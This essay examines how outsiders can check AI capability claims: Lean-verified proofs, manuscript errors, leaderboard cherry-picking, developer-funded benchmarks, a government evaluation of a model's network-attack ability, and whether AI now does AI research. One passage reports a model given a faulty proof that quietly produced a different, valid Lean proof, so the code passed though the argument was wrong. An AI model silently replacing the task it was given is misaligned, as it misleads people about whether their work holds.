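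Checking that the statement matches the problem is harder when the problem needs elaborate definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, "exists" as a mathematical object. This is half of another famous problem, and the other half, whether the theory rules out massless particles, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists spent about two weeks on the claim and confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code corresponds to the first half. The committee published about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to fully understand. The case for this result therefore relies more on the judgement of a small group, though outsiders can now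 examine the code.

A Lean check also does not certify a written paper that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a polynomial:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that a polynomial p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The code passed Lean's check even though the original argument was wrong.

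### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts, while in C and D it can break down under a smooth force.

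OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. For any velocity and pressure, the equation gives the force that would produce them. The hard part is finding a velocity that becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, which requires huge terms in the equation to cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its core shrinks and speeds up.

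By OpenAI's account, its staff heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that two Millennium problems had been solved. They then assigned agents running an unreleased model to all six open problems. A group with around 10,000 agents working at once found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

On the evening of 7 September, before OpenAI had announced anything, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They published Lean code for this and two related results.

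OpenAI announced its own result on 8 September in a call with reporters. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) pointed out that outsiders could check Buckmaster and Alpöge's work but not yet OpenAI's. OpenAI soon published the paper and the Lean code, and The Next Web corrected the earlier report in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Experts accepted the theorem quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check had made mathematicians confident in the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought it was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the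 proof was correct.

#### The dispute over its origins

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In a statement on 7 September, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started its effort after learning of their progress and adopted their method. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions, which contained drafts of the project. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), he was told the model did not look up user data but got no answer about training. He also said OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

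Bubeck, the lead author of "Sparks of AGI", said in the press briefing that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts, models or proof. The company recognised that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and said that its own Euler proof was for the version without one. It thought it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but acknowledged that it could not rule this out.

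The similarity between the methods is weak evidence for Buckmaster's suspicion. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's, but that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have learned the approach from earlier papers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. Records of the training data, which only OpenAI has, would be much better evidence.

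Even if the rumour contained no mathematics, it may also have helped OpenAI decide whether to spend millions of dollars on such problems, because it suggested that they might now be within reach.

This affects how impressive the result is as evidence of the model's ability, but not whether the theorem is true. If the model had learned from the pair's drafts, it would deserve less credit for the idea, though it would probably still have had to do much of the work, since the pair had not announced a Navier–Stokes proof.

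#### The status of the claim by late November 2026

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's 166-page paper with its Lean code and found that the two do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The code contains a complete proof of its own, so the theorem does not depend on the paper's version of these steps. The team does not claim to have found an error in the paper's argument, but the Lean check does not guarantee that the argument is correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

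Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text into code. Experts can still compare an individual paper with its code, as the team did.

The Clay Institute has not accepted OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and its rules do not yet allow it to. A solution must appear in an approved publication, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

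OpenAI's fluid also needs an outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up without one. That would disprove statement A or B and also prove C or D, which allow the force to be zero. This claim is less secure. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that it depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

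### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. They include claimed solutions to well-known problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI accepts that those without them may contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October, the day after their release, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

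Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that figure includes only errors people noticed almost immediately. Reviewers will need much longer to read the rest. The manuscripts are also not 722 independent pieces of evidence, because one mistake can affect a whole group, as it did here.

By OpenAI's own description, only some of the results in the collection have Lean proofs. Those results are probably correct if someone has confirmed their formal statements, while the rest are claims awaiting review. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an outside group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning but not its prompts, so readers cannot tell how much direction people gave the model.

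### Why failed attempts matter

Readers can learn little about a model's ability from a list of solved problems unless they know how many it tried. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (about 3%) under a fixed computing budget, and reportedly 5 (about 7%) across all attempts. Someone who gave Astra another problem like these should expect it to fail, even though an announcement that it had solved five Erdős problems would be accurate.

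To obtain the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, a figure that TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also reports. If each of the 372 groups solved one problem, the model would have solved 9% of them. Its actual success rate may be higher or lower, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. The 9% also cannot be compared with Astra's 3%, since the problems and budgets were different.

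Failures matter for correctness as well when people have to judge the proofs. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, proves 400 results correctly and produces plausible but wrong proofs for the other 3,600. If reviewers mistakenly accept 5% of the wrong ones, they will accept 180 along with the 400 correct proofs:

180 / (180 + 400) ≈ 31%

Almost a third of the accepted results would be wrong, even though the reviewers caught 95% of the errors. Checking the proofs in Lean would remove nearly all the wrong results, provided the formal statements correctly expressed the claims. The model's failed attempts would then be no reason to doubt its successful proofs, and would matter only for predicting how it will do on other problems.

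OpenAI's agents tried six Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and had solved one, Navier–Stokes, by the time of the announcement. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team had not expected to solve any. OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising, so the six attempts did not get equal effort. The company used about 300 billion output tokens across everything it tried, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. NPR estimates that this would cost $15–20 million in total, and $6–10 million for Navier–Stokes alone, at the prices of OpenAI's best public model. A mathematician with an ordinary budget should not expect similar results from the same model.

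### Does an answer without an explanation matter?

Mathematicians wanted a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem partly for the ideas it would bring. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. OpenAI's paper has so far provided little such insight. Gómez-Serrano said it was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 Fields medallists who criticised the AI companies' "misaligned goals" in a statement on 11 September, said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof.

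At a forum in Heidelberg four days later, Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, dismissed the announcement as "some kind of PR". He argued that the point of the Millennium problems is to offer a new view of related questions, and that a long machine-made proof is unlikely to do this. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who had joined OpenAI in July, thought the argument was drawing attention away from the main news, that an AI system had solved a Millennium problem.

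Their views are compatible because they answer different questions. An unreadable proof may contribute little to mathematics and still be strong evidence of what an AI system can do. It may also become more valuable to mathematics if people manage to simplify it. Alpöge himself wrote of the Riemann proof that the code "is full of garbage" and that most of the argument would probably turn out to be unnecessary. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended the proof's release and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

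The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, signed by more than 150 experts, advises governments not to "believe the hype", because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It recommends consulting experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. Futurism reports that the declaration came out about a month after OpenAI's unit distance announcement. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a signatory who heads computer science at Oxford, warned in a separate statement that AI systems can produce wrong arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs.

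Experts later found both the errors in the October manuscripts and the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper, which supports the advice to consult them. Goldberg's warning about plausible errors still applies to proofs that nobody has formalised, but much less to those that have passed a careful Lean check. A government that took "don't believe the hype" to mean that AI could not solve major open problems would have been wrong within months. Tsimerman was not responding to the declaration when he spoke in Heidelberg, but his worry that people were underestimating AI's abilities is a fair answer to that reading of it.

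### How much did people contribute?

People played some part in all of these results. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, told the agents about the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. OpenAI says the agents did the mathematics. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps he had not yet mastered. This is evidence of what Claude can do when an expert directs it, but not of what it would do with only the problem statement.

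Anthropic's claim about an enzyme is hard to assess because it is unclear how much Claude contributed. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" can mean anything from suggesting the central idea to tidying up an analysis.

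To judge how much Claude contributed to the discovery, researchers would need to see what the Copenhagen group knew before using Claude, what it told the model and what Claude added. They could also give Claude only the information that was public at the time and see whether it reached the same conclusion. If it repeatedly did, the group's unpublished findings were probably not essential. If it succeeded only with those findings, Claude's contribution was an analysis of other people's discovery, which may still have saved them a lot of time.

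### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, so experts have to examine the data themselves. In November 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that in 17 days its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted. Software proposed the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Machine learning then identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.

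The A-Lab team had published its failures along with its successes, but whether its materials were new depended on whether the software had identified them correctly. In 2024, the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the diffraction data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. Some of the software's analyses fitted the diffraction patterns poorly. A more common problem was that the predicted crystals had each element in its own positions, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

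Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully. The score of 41 out of 58 had seemed to measure both the laboratory's autonomy and its discoveries. The claim that a laboratory could run such experiments largely by itself held up better than the claim of discovery, because the robots had made the powders.

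## What can outsiders establish about a closed group's claims?

The chemists who disputed the A-Lab's 41 materials could do so because they had diffraction data to examine. With a closed model, the claims that outsiders can check depend on how much access they have:

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement | Whether the claim fits earlier results, and whether any published output, such as a proof, is correct | Whether the examples are typical |
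| Public use | What the released version does on new tasks, how often it succeeds and what it costs | What an earlier or unreleased version did, and what the model trained on |
| Early access | Whether the model has an ability that safeguards will later block | Whether the company releases the same version |
| Run records | Whether cheating, human help or a faulty test affected a score | Whether the developer left out other runs |
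| Work inside the company | What was in the training data, how many versions the developer tried and how staff use the model | Whatever the company still withholds |

Outsiders can test most claims about what a product does once it is open to public use. They cannot find out this way what the model was trained on, so Marcus's complaint about GPT-4's secret training data still applies. They also cannot confirm a company's figures for how much of its own research AI carries out.

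Outsiders who get more access are often less free to publish what they learn. Anyone can publish findings about a released model, but evaluators who see confidential material usually have to accept limits on what they disclose.

### When a model changes but keeps its name

A developer can make a published test impossible to repeat by updating the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether certain numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

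Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, in response to the many people who had concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. A model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly and can change whether the model displays an ability in response to the same prompt.

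Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which tested only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Both versions were mostly guessing, and they differed only in which answer they guessed.

The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and its results for June fit this objection. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about nearly all the composites but only 2.4% of the primes. The March version's 84% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a program could score about the same by calling numbers composite if they are even or end in 5, and prime otherwise. About two thirds of the composites in the range the researchers used are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor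 had excluded composites with small factors, so the shortcut would have failed on their test. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 took the shortcut, and its steps were mostly sound in eight answers that the researchers inspected.

There is clearer evidence that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, since its average answer on this task shrank from 638 characters to 4. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

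If a test in June fails to reproduce a result from March, the original claim may have been false, or the model may need a different prompt. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models so that customers could keep using the same one, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the company maintained each version for only a few months. Once a version is withdrawn, outsiders can't repeat the original test, so a failed replication is weak evidence against the claim. Saved records still help outsiders check a result. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, which made it much easier for others to find the flaw in their study.

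### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which on the site's scale predicts:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 50-point lead should therefore win about 57% of votes against its rival, if we ignore ties.

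Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions in private without having to publish most of the scores. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 such versions and Google tested 10.

If a company picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score will on average be too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points more than a single version would. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

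The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

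The objection about the spread is sound. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. With a standard deviation of 10, the gain would be only about 19 points. The cause of the spread also matters, because new votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but the higher score is deserved if the chosen version really is better and the company releases it.

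Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise, at least until new votes arrive. Willison was disappointed that the site's first replies did not address such cherry-picking. Readers could also better judge how well a company builds models if they saw the scores it withheld.

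Private testing also gives companies data on what visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not measure the effect on the live ranking. The result still shows that developers can fit a model to this kind of question without improving it much on other tasks.

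Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of their models less often than its rivals. They disclosed this in the paper. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Its plans did not include the researchers' first recommendation, which was to publish the withheld scores.

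In April 2025, Meta advertised an LMArena score for Llama 4 that new votes could not correct, because Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released. The Decoder reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick came second but fell to fifth after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters.

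LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. It was therefore fairly strong, but not the second best model in the world.

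Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. His account carries weight because he worked there, though he was leaving to found his own AI company. Outsiders had found the discrepancy long before he spoke, partly because Meta had published the weights, so anyone could run the released model.

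### When the developer pays for the test

In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had scored just over 25% on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

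Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

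OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, as Epoch acknowledged in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a developer that can see a test may also use it to choose training methods or decide which version to announce. The 25% score was OpenAI's own measurement on a test it owned, and outsiders could not confirm it at the time.

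To run its own check, Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of the problems from OpenAI, but it was still finalising this set after the o3 announcement. A set of 50 can reveal a large advantage from having the solutions, but not a modest one. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems and 10% on these, the gap would be about three standard errors. If it scored 17% on these, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. OpenAI receives the text of the 50 problems, so it could still work out the solutions itself.

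Difficult tests need funding, and Epoch AI had approached several funders before it partnered with OpenAI. The agreement lets Epoch AI test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. But Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else, so OpenAI can study questions that its rivals can't see. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest like this only if they know about it when the score is published.

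### Closed data in academic research

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about the effects of AI at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the student claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations. Journalists covered the paper widely, and economists discussed it as evidence about AI and science.

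In May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the student's paper to be withdrawn from the server where the student had posted it and from the journal considering it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, had reported their concerns to the university and said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

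Privacy law prevented MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so outsiders still do not know exactly what was wrong with the paper. They have to trust the university's judgement, as they had trusted the student's data. That judgement is more credible because MIT had little to gain from discrediting its own student's work. The withdrawal means that the paper's figures should no longer count as evidence for or against the claim that AI helps materials scientists.

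#### The dispute over AlphaChip

In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system, which Google now calls AlphaChip, could arrange the parts of a computer chip in under six hours. They claimed its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the chip design expert Igor Markov objected that the *Nature* paper had left out critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce the results.

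A group led from the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce them anyway. It concluded that AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, an older method that improves a layout through many random changes. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the critics had not run the published method. The critics then repeated their tests in a revised version of their work, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*:

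| Google's objection | Change in the new tests |
|---|---|
| The system had not practised on other chips first | The critics started from a practised version that Google released in August 2024 |
| It had 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512 | They used 256, and cited Google's own work to argue that more would only save time |
| It had 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | They kept 8, because Google's own published example also used 8 |
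| Training stopped too early | They doubled the recommended number of training rounds |
| The test chips used outdated technology | They added 7-nanometre designs |

Simulated annealing and human engineers still did better than AlphaChip, and annealing needed far less computing power.

Google's best evidence comes from its own products. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. They argue that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper. *Nature* investigated the complaints and in 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. But outsiders cannot test whether annealing would have done as well on Google's chip designs, because the designs are confidential. Goldie and colleagues also say that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal test,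 but the tools' licences forbid a public comparison.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own work, and Kahng was the senior author of one of the methods Google claimed to have beaten. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools and had helped write one of the evaluations he reviewed, without disclosing either fact.

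Both sides may be right about the systems they tested. AlphaChip may work well inside Google after training on Google's private designs, while the public version does no better than annealing on public designs. The broader claim, that the method is better than earlier ones, remains unproven. Cheng and colleagues say that the data and code were still not fully available in November 2025. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM that people could not call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published evidence on public benchmarks.

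### Claude Mythos Preview, a partly checked claim

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company claimed the model was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities that people had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. It also suggested the model was too dangerous to release to the public, so most researchers could not test the claim.

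The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

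The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This difference is not strong evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The institute noted that later versions of one model can change its estimates, so a finding about "Mythos Preview" needs a date or a version number. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's model was no longer the only one with this ability.

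The simulated networks had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise Mythos for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some commentators saw this gap as a reason to doubt Anthropic. On the technology site DIGIT, Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the fundamental threat the company claimed. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos did about as well as its rivals on separate, easier tasks. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, advised security teams to look past the marketing, though his employer, Airbus Protect, sells security services.

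The sceptics are right that nobody had shown Mythos breaking into a well-defended network, but the institute had not tested this, so the model had not failed at it either. The similar scores on easier tasks are also weak evidence against Anthropic, because several models already solved most of those tasks, which left little room to separate them. Mythos's lead appeared on the long attack, which requires many steps in a row.

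The simulations do not directly test Anthropic's claim about overlooked vulnerabilities in real software. Outsiders can check that claim one bug at a time, once the software's makers have confirmed the bug and released a fix. To judge the model's efficiency, outsiders would also need to know how many of its reports were false alarms.

### How outsiders could learn more

Private tests run by outside groups make it harder for developers to train on the questions or report only their best score. But everyone else then has to trust the group that runs the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena and the company Scale AI among these private evaluators, and warns that models can be fitted too closely to the questions a leaderboard favours. A good private test would therefore come with a public account of who funds it, who has seen the questions and how many versions each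 developer has submitted.

Evaluators work with AI companies on different terms. Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which publishes findings on its own website but needs companies to give it early access. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A company with that right could remove an unwelcome finding without readers knowing, which makes a favourable report somewhat weaker evidence.

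Anyone can check published run records for faults without needing an agreement with the company. During the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena released more than 2,000 of its contests between models so people could see which answers voters had preferred. Publishing records can also reveal test questions, trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, so some are suitable only for trusted reviewers. Even a complete record of one run does not show how many others the company discarded. A company could address this by registering its runs with an outside group in advance.

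Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could check its training data and count the versions it tried. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These pledges will help outsiders most if the evaluators can publish without the company's approval and if their pay does not depend on what they find. Otherwise the public would have to trust evaluators whose evidence it could not see, as it did with MIT's review.

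The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that do not depend on a company's consent. The Commission can demand documents about general-purpose AI models. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious, large-scale risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

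The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use them. It must also protect trade secrets, which will limit what it can publish. Its inspections are meant to check whether companies obey the law and to investigate serious risks. A model's ability to attack computer networks could justify an inspection, but an inflated score on a mathematics test probably would not.

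## How are claims that AI now does AI research tested?

AI companies say their models now do some of the work of AI research. Safety researchers care about this claim because AI systems that help build better AI systems could make each advance come sooner than the last, leaving people less time to find and fix safety problems. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a system would design and build its own successor without human help. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about faster AI progress alongside the company's evidence of it. Pachocki wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

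People who say that AI does AI research may have any of four measures in mind:

| Measure | Example | Why a high figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | AI may be adding code on top of what people write |
| Share of research led | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | AI may be leading minor or extra tasks |
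| Speed of one task | Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast | Other tasks may take as long as before |
| Overall rate of progress | How much better new models become in a year | More staff or computing power may be the cause |

Only the overall rate of progress directly answers the safety question, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

### The share of code that Claude writes

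Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that Claude wrote 80% of the lines of code that entered the company's production codebase. Anthropic used its own records to identify which lines Claude had written. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the records miss some of Claude's code and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

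The line count does not show who decided what to build, how much correction Claude needed or whether the code helped produce a better model. Nor does a high share for Claude mean that people write less code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had written as much by hand as before and Claude had added the rest, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%. Anthropic says that its engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, but this cannot be inferred from the percentage alone.

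Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

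METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Weak survey data are therefore a poor basis for either reassurance or claims of rapid acceleration.

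### The share of research that Claude leads

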